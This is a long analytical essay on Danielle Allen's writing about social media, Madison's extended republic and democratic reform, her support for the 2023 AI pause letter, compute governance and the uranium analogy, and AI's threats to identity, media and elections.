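# Danielle Allen's Washington Post columns on AI, democracy and regulation

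## The argument about social media and the Constitution, 2021 to early 2023

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard University, wrote about democracy and technology as a contributing columnist for the Washington Post until she resigned in October 2024. In April 2023 she wrote a column about generative AI, meaning systems such as GPT-4 that produce text, images, sound or code on request. She drew on an argument about social media and the United States Constitution that she had been making in the Post since August 2022, and on a paper about AI that she had co-written in 2021. In these columns, Allen treats the regulation of AI as a problem of constitutional design, a subject she had worked on for years before chatbots became widely known.

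Allen trained as a classicist and political theorist and has written books on Athenian punishment, the Declaration of Independence and democratic citizenship. From 2017 she co-chaired a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that held about 50 listening sessions around the country. Its report, *Our Common Purpose*, came out in June 2020 with 31 recommendations for reforming American democracy (Allen, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). Allen was already writing for the Post at the time. She gave up the column in December 2020 to explore a run for governor of Massachusetts as a Democrat, ended the campaign in February 2022 and then rejoined the paper (Ahmed, *Allen joins Washington Post Opinions section as contributing columnist*).

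### The column of 15 August 2022

In *How social media has undermined our constitutional architecture*, Allen (2022) argues bluntly that the United States has a crisis of representation and that Facebook is the cause. She means that the Constitution works through representation, which needed certain conditions, and that one of those conditions has gone. She compares the result to a building that still stands after a truck has hit a supporting wall, but shifts in the wind.

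Allen's argument starts in the 1780s, when the United States was governed under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Congress could not reliably gather a quorum or raise the money to pay its war debts. Allen blames polarisation, then called "faction", and says the framers wrote the Constitution to cure it. James Madison explained the cure in Federalist 10, one of the newspaper essays he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in support of ratification.

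Allen says teachers usually present only half of that cure. Disagreement comes with freedom, so a government cannot stamp it out, but it can pass opinion through elected representatives, who meet from all over the country and moderate what their constituents want. The neglected half is geography. In a large country with slow communications, people with extreme views would have trouble finding one another and acting together. A factious leader might stir up one state without stirring up the rest. People who wanted a national hearing would therefore have to go through their representatives, so the moderating effect of representation depended on distance.

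Facebook and the platforms that followed it removed the distance. Allen does not accuse the companies of intending this, and compares them to a child who breaks a lamp with a beach ball. But she concludes that representation "as designed cannot work under current conditions" and that the country needs something new to support it. She calls this work democracy renovation, which means changing representative institutions so that they work today while keeping the old principles of self-government.

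A historian who excerpted the column at Current (2022) planned to teach it alongside Federalist 10. Others had made similar arguments before Allen. Axios' *The Founding Fathers vs. social media* (2018) reported a talk in which the constitutional scholar Jeffrey Rosen said that a republic was supposed to slow deliberation down until reason could prevail, and that social media worked against this. Rosen also made the case in The Atlantic, in *America Is Living James Madison's Nightmare* (2018). He worried mainly about speed, while Allen emphasizes which people can find one another.

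### Was distance really the safeguard?

Allen treats faction and polarisation as the same thing, but Madison's definition of faction is narrower. *Federalist No. 10*, as reproduced by The Great Thinkers, defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. Two parties can be very far apart without either being a faction in this sense. Madison also worried far more about majority factions. Weiner's *After Federalist No. 10* (2017) points out that the essay deals with minority factions in two sentences, on the ground that the majority can outvote them. The extremists who meet on Facebook are mostly minorities. Allen can reply that Madison expected even a minority faction to be able to "clog the administration" and "convulse the society", which fairly describes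 her complaint. But he saw distance between citizens chiefly as a remedy for majority factions.

The column also quotes Madison as saying that if you extend the sphere of the country, "it will be more difficult" for people with a common motive to discover their strength, but an ellipsis removes his first reason for wanting a large republic, that "you take in a greater variety of parties and interests". That variety does not depend on slow communication, and Colleen Sheehan, a political scientist who has written extensively on Madison, bases her answer to the pessimists on it. In an essay for the National Constitution Center, Sheehan grants that technology has defeated the delay that distance once imposed, but argues that the number of economic interests, religious groups and ideologies still makes an oppressive majority hard to assemble. Sheehan (2026), in *That Honorable Determination*,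 lists the size of the territory as one of several means by which Madison hoped to refine public opinion, along with federalism, two legislative chambers, the separation of powers and a free press.

Madison himself saw some good in faster communication. In *Public Opinion*, an essay in the National Gazette of 19 December 1791, he described good roads, commerce and the circulation of newspapers as "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits", and called this favourable to liberty where the territory was too large. In 1834, near the end of his life, he was also optimistic about steamboats and railways. Weiner's way of reconciling these passages with Federalist 10 seems right. He argues that citizens need enough communication to combine against a government that abuses them, but that more speed beyond that point only takes away the time in which passions cool. On this reading, Madison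 could have welcomed the newspaper and still been alarmed by Twitter, and a weaker form of Allen's argument holds.

Hamilton would have disputed even Allen's premise that a large territory helps prevent majority factions. Sheehan (2004), in *Madison v. Hamilton*, recounts that he doubted this at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He argued that the representatives of a big country still meet in one room, where a demagogue can sway them just as well as in a small country. If Hamilton was correct, the geographic barrier that Facebook removed had never done much to prevent factions.

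Sheehan credits the telegraph, the telephone and radio with first greatly shrinking the world, well before television and the internet. An essay in the journal Starting Points groups network television, cable and talk radio with the internet as media whose immediacy shrinks Madison's extended republic, though its author thinks the internet is different in kind. Weiner notes that Yuval Levin had predicted the loss of distance between politicians and voters some fifteen years earlier, which would be before Facebook existed. These earlier dates make slow erosion look like a better picture than a sudden collision with a truck. Allen could reply that Facebook differs from the earlier media, although the column does not spell this out. Radio and television carry a few voices to millions of listeners who cannot hear one another, whereas a Facebook group lets those listeners see how many they are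 and organise, which is specifically what Madison thought a large country would prevent.

Measurements of polarisation only partly support her. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared age groups in American survey data going back to the 1990s, and found that polarisation had grown more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet and social media much more. That is hard to reconcile with Facebook being *the* cause. But in an experiment, Gentzkow and other colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left had less polarised views on policy afterwards than those who stayed, though their hostility to the other party did not drop significantly. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated in 2017 that an older medium, cable news, could explain about two thirds of the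 rise in polarisation among the American public over the years they studied.

So social media probably contributes something to a trend that was already under way. But these studies measure the average citizen, while Allen's mechanism concerns a small number of people who can now coordinate. Their coordination could become much easier without any change in average opinion. Some critics reject this kind of explanation altogether. *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay* looks for the causes of democratic decay in social and historical conditions rather than in algorithms and how brains process information, and an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that online factions still cannot easily get around the protections of a federal, representative system.

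### Democracy renovation

The August column proposes four remedies, all taken from or close to *Our Common Purpose* and none involving regulation of Facebook. The first is a larger House of Representatives. The second is districts that elect several members each. The third is ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates and a vote for an eliminated candidate passes to that voter's next choice. Together, the second and third would let a party with a third of the vote in a region win a seat there, where today it may win none. (Allen has sat since 2022 on the board of FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting.) The fourth is what she calls civic infrastructure, meaning the people, places and programmes that help citizens solve local problems across their divisions.

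In January 2023 Allen began a series in the Post on these reforms. *America is in a 'Great Pulling Apart'. Can we pull together?* (Allen, 2023) describes a country that has grown more divided since her birth in 1971, through rising inequality, mass incarceration and political division. She became alarmed in 2013, when Congress's approval rating was 9 percent. The American Academy's summary of the column lists polarisation and misinformation as symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that institutions are strained by the scale and complexity of the country's needs. This differs from the diagnosis she had offered five months earlier, and it is more plausible because Facebook cannot have started a process that began in the 1970s.

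In the second instalment, *The House was Supposed to Grow with the Population*, published on 28 February, Allen (2023) argues for enlarging the House. She explains that the framers expected the chamber to grow after every census, but a 1929 law in effect froze it at 435 members. Each member now represents about 760,000 people on average. Campaigns in districts of that size cost more, which makes candidates depend on donors, and newcomers and members of minority groups find it harder to run. Allen also ties the proposal to her worry about faction, because voters who never come near their representative know little about that person, and polarising national stories and misinformation take the place of that knowledge. In *Let the House grow!*, a separate piece for Harvard's news site, Allen (2022) argues that a better Electoral College also needs a House that can expand, since each state's electoral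 votes depend partly on its number of seats.

For the same series, Allen worked with the architect Michael Murphy, and they found that the existing House chamber could hold nearly four times as many members, according to PBS's *Political theorist promotes Our Common Purpose plan to reinvent American democracy*. Even then, each member would represent roughly 190,000 people. A larger, political obstacle, which Judy Woodruff raised with Allen in the PBS interview, is that members of Congress would have to vote to dilute their own power.

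The proposal also addresses only part of the problem. Smaller districts bring representatives closer to voters, which may restore their role in filtering public opinion, but they do nothing to disperse extremists again. Some of Madison's own arguments also count against the proposal. He thought that large constituencies would tend to choose better representatives, and in Federalist 55, the essay Rosen cited in his 2018 talk, he warned that passion overcomes reason in very large assemblies. Allen's best defence is that 435 members for a population of well over 300 million is nowhere near the ratio Madison had in mind.

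### Power-sharing and plurality

The reforms rest on a theory of justice that Allen calls power-sharing liberalism. In RadicalxChange's *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism*, she writes that older kinds of liberalism promised to advance everyone's rights while reserving power to a few. In her version, all citizens must share power and responsibility, and no group may monopolize power in politics, the economy or social life. She states the theory in full in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (Allen 2023). A review in Commonweal lists the book's three principles: citizens must be political equals; a just society may not trade away either people's freedom from interference or their freedom to take part in governing; and social differences must never leave some people at the mercy of others, a principle Allen calls "difference without domination".

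This explains why an unresponsive Congress troubles Allen so much. If taking part in government is a component of justice, then a well-run country whose citizens have no real say is still unjust. This view also leaves her theory open to an objection. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, argues that she counts on healthy legislatures to deliver justice, and that this hope is unlikely to be met.

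She had applied much the same standard to AI before she returned to the Post. In December 2021, Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics published *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which Allen co-wrote with six others. The paper attacks "actually existing AI", its term for the programme of the leading laboratories, and identifies three commitments in it. The laboratories measure success by whether machines match or beat humans. They also prize autonomy, so they count a system as more intelligent the less it relies on people. These two commitments lead to the third, centralisation, because a project that aims at one self-sufficient intelligence has reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and as few people as possible around it. The paper's example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees.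 It compares this ratio of money to people with that of Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, in 1975.

The paper argues that technology designed to replace workers, rather than to create new tasks for them, produces little growth and much inequality. It cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, one of the co-authors, and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality since the mid-1970s. The paper acknowledges that most of that automation came before modern AI, so the figure applies to AI only by analogy. It also blames social media software that maximises engagement for driving people towards outrage. The August 2022 column attributed the harm to connecting people at all, whereas the paper attributes it to how a company ranks what they see, which the company or a regulator could change.

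The authors' deeper objection is theoretical. They argue that intelligence belongs to groups and cultures more than to isolated minds, so a machine built to be autonomous rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. A system that pursues a fixed target without people to correct it will also tend to over-optimise whatever it measures. The technical argument has held up less well than the political one. General-purpose models from a handful of companies have advanced much further than a reader of the paper would have guessed, but their success does not answer the complaint about who controls them.

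Siddarth and colleagues propose plurality, meaning technology that supports cooperation among diverse people, as the alternative to a single centralised and autonomous intelligence. They want systems that complement human abilities, let the people affected help set goals, and develop in many places at once, building on each other. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan, where civic programmers built online platforms for finding consensus on public questions. By the paper's count, more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part. Siddarth and colleagues admit that they have no overall measure of what such projects achieve, partly, they say, because nobody funds the measuring.

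They have less to say about restraining the laboratories themselves. In the paper, they treat governance, safety work and redistribution as useful but secondary, and liken reform of this kind to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They propose that companies report how their technology affects the distribution of power, and that people whose data trains a model share in the proceeds. They hardly discuss what a government should do about a powerful model that a company has already built and put on sale, a question that became urgent with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

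## The April 2023 column and the call for a pause

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Allen signed it. She explained why in her Post column of 26 April 2023, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) summarised under the same title. The column belongs to the series on democratic reform she had begun in January. Allen worries mainly about whether American institutions can govern the new systems, and much less about how intelligent the systems are.

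### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control. The Institute and its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and institutions able to cope with the disruption AI would cause, "especially to democracy".

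The open letter asked for a pause only on training systems larger than GPT-4, which very few developers could do. The Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and companies could keep selling their existing systems. Some reporting, such as GBH's *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of artificial intelligence* (2023), described the request more broadly, as a pause on all AI development.

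Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Daron Acemoglu, one of Allen's co-authors on the 2021 paper, also signed. The Institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign.

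Allen endorsed a letter she had not written, and parts of it fit poorly with her own work. It raises the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace us, which is close to the picture of a single rival intelligence that she and her co-authors had rejected in 2021. But she agreed completely with its statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

### Allen's argument

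The argument of the column runs roughly as follows:

1. American democracy is already weak, because social media has removed distance as a brake on faction and the reforms that might replace it have barely begun.
2. Generative AI will add to the strain by helping bad actors spread misinformation and by automating a good deal of white-collar work.
3. A few engineers at a few laboratories are setting the direction of the technology for everyone.
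4. Institutions need time to learn what these systems are, how to govern them and how to hold people accountable for making and using them.
5. The laboratories should therefore pause, and the country should use the time.

AlterNet's *'I'm worried': Harvard professor explains why AI technology could imperil democracy* quotes a passage in which Allen writes that a healthy democracy could put AI to good use "in countless ways", defend itself against those who misuse it and plan for the economic changes. She doubts whether the United States is such a democracy.

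She writes that people used to worry about the jobs of truck drivers and must now worry about those of lawyers, coders and anyone who lives off intellectual property. She says the advance will raise productivity "but also supercharge dislocation", as reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project. She had been blunter about misinformation in her interview with GBH at the end of March. According to Harvard Kennedy School, she said the world was already drowning in it and feared that AI could now impersonate anyone with a digital footprint.

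Allen reproduces OpenAI's list of prohibited uses to show the range of possible misuse. The list, which *Untouched by human hands* on Digby's Blog copies out, includes malware, weapons development, payday lending, astroturfing and the mass production of campaign material. This is a clever choice, since a company that bans a use presumably thinks its product could serve it. But we can't infer from a ban how often people attempt the use or how much damage they do.

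The complaint about a few engineers draws the most on Allen's power-sharing liberalism, which holds that a small group that chooses for everyone wrongs them even when it chooses well. It would still hold even if her forecasts about misinformation and jobs were wrong. She repeated it at Rutgers University in November 2023. The Daily Targum's *What is at stake with AI* (2023) reports that she said about 100 people at OpenAI were determining the design of models that would transform every sector of life.

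The argument is weakest in connecting the harms to the remedy. GPT-4 was already on sale, and under the pause anyone who wanted to write propaganda or replace junior lawyers could have gone on using it. A pause could at most have kept the problem from growing while institutions caught up. The Institute made this case in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief published two weeks before the column, saying that a pause "would hold the moving target still". That is a reasonable argument for delay, but the value of a delay depends on what the government does with the time.

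### The "sparks" dispute

Allen also reports a disagreement over how advanced the new models were. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. After testing the model on problems from mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, they concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wrote the same month that the recent breakthroughs had not brought such a system substantially closer. Digby's Blog mistakenly attributes the finding of "sparks" to research by Allen, who had run no such experiments.

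Allen does not try to settle the question. She writes that the near-term benefits and potential harms are already clear "regardless of which side of the debate one comes down on". She adds in passing that she thinks it is time to work out how to regulate an intelligence whose behaviour we cannot predict, but her argument does not depend on this. Even if Gates was right and GPT-4 was nowhere near general intelligence, it could still produce thousands of fake letters from voters, a handful of firms would still control it, and Congress would be no better prepared.

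This makes the argument hard to dismiss as science fiction. But if generative AI only makes propaganda and office work cheaper, it resembles earlier technologies that nobody paused, and Allen needs another reason to treat it differently. The best candidate is speed. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who also signed the letter, compares ChatGPT with the car in *Memo to Washington* (2023). ChatGPT had 100 million users within weeks, whereas the world took more than 50 years to reach 100 million cars after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. During those years, societies developed traffic laws, insurance and seat belts.

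### What the column asks for

Allen makes four specific requests, all of which could be met without a pause. She wants more public money for third-party auditing, so that people independent of the companies can find out what models can do and what data they were trained on. At the time, the United States required no such examination before a company released a powerful model. The Institute's brief went further than Allen and called for mandatory audits, with a certificate before release. The difference matters because, even with funding, auditors need a company's consent or a law to get access to its training data.

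She also wants faster work on standards, building on that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The Future of Life Institute complained that even companies that followed it could "accept" the risks they created for everybody else. Opponents of a pause cited the same framework as evidence that the existing approach was working.

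Another request concerns democracy. The Commerce Department had recently invited public comment on possible rules for AI, and Allen asks whether AI tools could make that process "more robust and meaningful". She had given examples on Ezra Klein's podcast earlier that month. In *Danielle Allen and Ezra Klein on A.I. and Deliberative Democracy*, Hudson quotes her praise for vTaiwan, a consultation process that uses software called Polis. Participants post statements of under 140 characters, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Allen also praised the "alignment assemblies" that Divya Siddarth, first author of the 2021 paper, was organising to give the public a say in the laboratories' decisions.

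Klein raised the worry that amateurs would demand things the technology cannot deliver. Allen replied that deliberation should first establish what people value, which is not a question for technocrats, and that negotiation starts where those values differ from what engineers can build. This answers Klein well, but fraud is a more practical problem. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality in 2017 were fake. Generative AI makes fakes cheaper to write and harder to spot, so a better comment process would need a way to check that commenters are real people.

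The remaining request is for "compute governance", a term Allen gets wrong. She defines it as regulating the use of "the massive amounts of energy necessary for the computing power" behind new models. Specialists use it to mean regulating AI through the computing power itself, above all through the chips. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* defines it as using compute to pursue policy goals.

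*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. A government can keep a physical object from someone, which is much harder with a file. Computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips. A government could therefore keep a register of advanced chips, require firms to report large training runs, or require several parties' approval for the riskiest runs.

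Electricity has few of these advantages. A power cut stops film streaming as well as model training, and a more efficient chip does more training on the same supply. Energy use is helpful mainly for detection, because a data centre that draws a lot of power is hard to hide. Allen may have been simplifying for newspaper readers, but a regulator who took her wording literally would control the wrong thing.

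### The comparison with uranium

Allen writes that compute governance would be "akin to regulating access to uranium". Sastry and colleagues work out the same analogy in an appendix. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models, much as miners and processors turn ore into material that a plant then enriches. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The energy in Allen's comparison then corresponds to the electricity that spins the centrifuges, which is not the main thing nuclear inspectors try to control. The comparison works far better with chips in place of energy, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

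Chips and nuclear goods both need heavy investment and have peaceful and dangerous uses, and officials can measure both. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The differences are serious too. Chips are easier to smuggle across a border because they are not radioactive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes. More importantly, a finished model is a file. Anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model, and needs much less computing power to run it than its developer needed to train it, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet in early March 2023, shortly before Allen wrote. Better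 algorithms and hardware also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that writers often use the analogy for purposes that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology. Allen did this on Klein's podcast when she mentioned gunpowder and nuclear power as inventions that can do good or harm and asked how long the world would take to agree on rules. In the column, though, she proposes a method of control, so her argument depends on the resemblance.

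I expect this method would also worry a philosopher of power-sharing. Nuclear controls restrict dangerous material to a few licensed holders, while Allen objects that AI is already in too few hands. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the main risks of compute governance, and recommend exempting small-scale computing and attaching procedural safeguards to any controls. Allen would need similar limits and safeguards, and would also need to explain how citizens control the regulator.

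### Objections to the pause

Stone signed the call for a pause to draw attention to the ways people could abuse AI, but he did not believe that a global, verifiable pause was "remotely realistic". The Institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a threshold. In 2023 such a run took thousands of specialised chips and several months, and few companies could attempt one. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which participants considered enforcing a longer ban in a similar way, by monitoring chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not take part.

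The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification. But Sastry and colleagues think that rival states would probably find mutual monitoring of their computations too intrusive with current techniques. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff at several AI companies were still asking Washington to support work on tools for pacing development, without asking any company to slow down yet. Stone was probably right about a global pause, although a short one among the leading laboratories looks more feasible. These replies come from the Institute and from specialists. Allen contributes indirectly, because the compute governance she asks for, properly understood, would supply some of the means for a pause.

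*Stop the AI Pause* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a unilateral halt would erode the advantage of democracies over China, and recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This is plausible if the pause ends on time, but the Future of Life Institute also admitted that the necessary reforms would take longer than six months, which gives people a reason to extend the pause. Rivalry at home was also a problem, as Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

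Allen's closest reply came at Rutgers, when she was asked about differences between national rules. She said that the Chinese government was developing AI within a governing framework, while the United States had left it to private companies. Her answer counters the idea that China has no AI rules, but it does not show that China would have slowed down, since a government that steers its AI industry can also speed it up.

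Others thought the letter exaggerated. Its first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models, and on 31 March all four published a statement criticising the letter. They objected to its talk of powerful digital minds, which they thought distracted from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Allen could accept most of this. Her own reply to the charge of exaggeration is the "regardless" passage, which is a good answer to anyone whose doubts are about human-level AI. The 2024 elections would still test her prediction about misinformation.

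The "regardless" passage is a weaker reply to the American Enterprise Institute's writers, who agreed that AI was potentially revolutionary. They argued that a pause would delay benefits such as earlier detection of strokes and cancers, and that civil rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products already covered many of the dangers. The medical example is weak, because software for reading scans did not need a model larger than GPT-4. The point about existing law is harder for Allen to answer. Courts and agencies can act while Congress is deadlocked, and her evidence of a weak democracy is mostly about Congress. She could answer that an agency enforcing old statutes has no mandate to decide the technology's direction, but that is an argument for new legislation more than for a pause.

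Allen asks for "a breather for some collective learning" and a chance to govern AI and to experiment with it. This is a more modest aim than repairing a democracy that, by her account, has been pulling apart since the 1970s, for which six months would be a very short time. She also recognized that governments are slow, telling Klein that alignment assemblies could gather meaningful public input faster than governments could. On the podcast she said that people were expecting the next major version of ChatGPT by the end of 2023. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, which came out only in August 2025. A six-month pause might therefore have had little effect on OpenAI and given institutions little extra time.

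No pause followed, and six months after the letter companies and consumers were adopting AI faster, according to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. Allen still thought the letter had done some good, and said at Rutgers that it had won policymakers' attention and pushed them towards regulation. She has since become more doubtful about starting with rules for AI. In a later interview, Gultasli's *Prof. Allen*, she says that asking which regulation would rein in a technology company is "operating at the wrong level", because the country first needs a government in which power lies with the people. She now puts fighting corruption and restoring voting rights ahead of any particular AI rule.

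## Elections, company power and the end of the columns, May 2023 to 2024

Allen kept writing for the Post for eighteen months after the April 2023 column, but there is no clear record of a second column about AI. According to Franklin Matters' *Sign up for the Democracy, Refreshed, newsletter from Post Opinions* (2024), she told readers in May 2024 that her columns over the past year had been about how to renovate democracy and were now available as a ten-week email course. South Hadley Democrats' *Renovating Democracy* (2023) recommended one of them, the 23 August 2023 column on whether fixing democracy is a partisan cause. Allen continued her argument about AI in an academic journal and at public events.

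### Collapse and singularity

In January 2024 Allen and Glen Weyl, who leads a research group at Microsoft, published *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* in the Journal of Democracy. The essay develops the column's complaint about the laboratories and describes two dangers. By "collapse" Allen and Weyl mean that the systems for identifying citizens and sharing reliable information stop working, which leads to chaos. By "singularity" they mean that power gathers in a few hands that voters cannot hold to account. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised "singularity" as a term for the point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to control. Allen and Weyl adapt it to the argument of Allen's 2021 paper, that the pursuit of one superior machine intelligence also centralises power. They think it makes little difference to self-government whether that power is held by a class of engineers,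 a few companies, an authoritarian state or a machine.

Allen and Weyl's account of collapse begins with identity. A state has to know who its citizens are before it can count their votes, and it identifies them by something they are (a fingerprint), something they know (a password) or something they have (a passport or a key). AI does little to weaken a fingerprint taken in person. But it makes documents, faces and voices easier to forge, so officials will rely more on secrets, and a model that pieces together public information can guess many of those. Allen and Weyl write that most people would expect Sherlock Holmes to work out which primary school they went to, and that the trouble starts when every fraudster has access to that kind of skill.

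The same skill threatens privacy. Groups that oppose a government need to plan without being overheard, and until now they have had some protection because expert snoops are rare and expensive. Allen and Weyl worry most about the loss of shared understanding. They cite Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes receive entertaining digital content that leaves them unable to act together, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper. If AI tailors everything to each reader, citizens may no longer share enough facts to act on.

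On singularity, Allen and Weyl compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. OpenAI had a few hundred employees and tens of billions of dollars in funding. The Manhattan Project had a similar budget after inflation, but over a thousand times as many people and at least a hundred times as many core scientists and engineers. Comparing total staff is a little unfair, because it leaves out the people who made OpenAI's chips and ran its data centres, so the comparison of core scientists and engineers is more telling. The government also gave the Manhattan Project one task and then dissolved it, whereas OpenAI's stated mission covers most economically valuable work.

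Their best argument is that this power operates more directly than a head of state's. A head of state has more formal authority than an engineer at OpenAI, but even a dictator has to work through layers of officials, who can delay or refuse. A design decision about a model reaches everyone who uses it directly. This makes the column's remark about a few engineers more precise.

The obvious remedy for each danger worsens the other. A government can fight collapse by restricting AI or slowing it down, but according to Allen and Weyl this concentrates power, partly because it gives up a technical lead to authoritarian states. It can fight concentration by encouraging companies to release their models for anyone to use, but this also gives fraudsters and propagandists access. Authoritarian governments have an easier task because they only need to avoid chaos.

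This passage gives a reason to oppose the slowdown that Allen had called for in a letter she signed ten months earlier. She could answer that a six-month pause is too short to entrench anyone, or that the letter covered only the few companies that already held the power. Neither defence appears in the essay, and its position is some distance from the column's.

### Identity, media and voice

Allen and Weyl consider three strategies. Societies could retreat from digital life and rely more on meeting in person, but that would leave the technology to authoritarians. They could contain AI by detecting and labelling what it produces, but that needs global cooperation and tends to favour a few large companies that can cope with the rules. Allen and Weyl prefer the third strategy, which they call mobilisation and which uses AI and modern cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions. They apply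 it to identity, media and voice.

Allen and Weyl's example of bad identity policy is the American Social Security number. Congress never meant it as a national identity number, but banks and employers came to treat it as one, and people have given theirs out so often that it is hardly secret. Allen and Weyl recommend tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let people prove one fact, such as that they are old enough to vote, without revealing anything else. Estonia already offers its public services through one secure digital system and punishes officials and companies that misuse the data. These proposals are the most practical part of the essay, and they would also help with the fake public comments that make online consultation unreliable.

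For media, they want platforms that reward agreement between people who usually disagree. They cite vTaiwan, the consultation process Allen had praised on Klein's podcast, and Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which displays a correction when users with differing views rate it as helpful. They admit that these systems are immature and assume good faith, an assumption that will fail as AI-run accounts multiply.

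Voice means giving the public a say in decisions, including those of the laboratories. Anthropic had used Polis, the software behind vTaiwan, to let members of the public help rewrite the principles that guide its model Claude. Allen and Weyl report that the result showed less bias against disabled people. OpenAI was paying for similar experiments. Allen and Weyl expect such practices to develop outside government, perhaps in towns first, and to gain legitimacy before power. They also imagine AI systems that talk with very large numbers of citizens and report to officials what those citizens want.

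This is a weak answer to the danger of singularity. A company that invites the public in can stop doing so, and until then it decides which questions to ask. Allen and Weyl credit the laboratories with not acting for profit alone, a charitable view from an essay with a co-author at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Allen has since called for something tougher, telling Gultasli that the United States needs another era of trust-busting like that of the early twentieth century, when the government broke up industrial monopolies.

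Allen and Weyl ask how a legislature based on geographic districts would fit with AI systems that can identify groups of like-minded citizens wherever they live, but they leave the question open. Identifying such groups is also in tension with Allen's August 2022 column, which argued that the Constitution worked because like-minded people could *not* easily find one another. An official process that sorted them into groups would complete the change that Facebook began. Polis partly avoids this problem because it sorts people to find statements on which the groups agree.

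### The warning about 2024

In May 2024 the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which Allen directs at Harvard, co-hosted a discussion of AI and that year's elections, which were due in at least 64 countries with about 49 percent of the world's population. The Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) reports her warning that the capacity to produce misinformation "absolutely swamps the capacity of fact checkers". She expected electoral systems to face many stress tests. She proposed that voters decide early which sources they trust and, to guard against deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), presume that what they see and hear is fictitious. She also proposed that governments invest in education that builds "digital competence", the ability to use AI tools and so to recognise what other people can do with them.

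Allen also thought campaigns would use AI to discourage people from voting, so she called for ranked-choice voting and universal voting, in which everyone is expected to take part. If nearly everybody votes, a campaign gains little by persuading its opponents' supporters to stay home. These proposals fit her habit of answering technological problems with constitutional reforms.

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, disagreed with the emphasis. He said that deepfakes were rare, that the media magnified them and that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem", because people might stop believing authentic material. This is a serious objection to Allen's second protection, because a citizen who presumes that every recording is fake won't be fooled by deepfakes but will also dismiss a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe.

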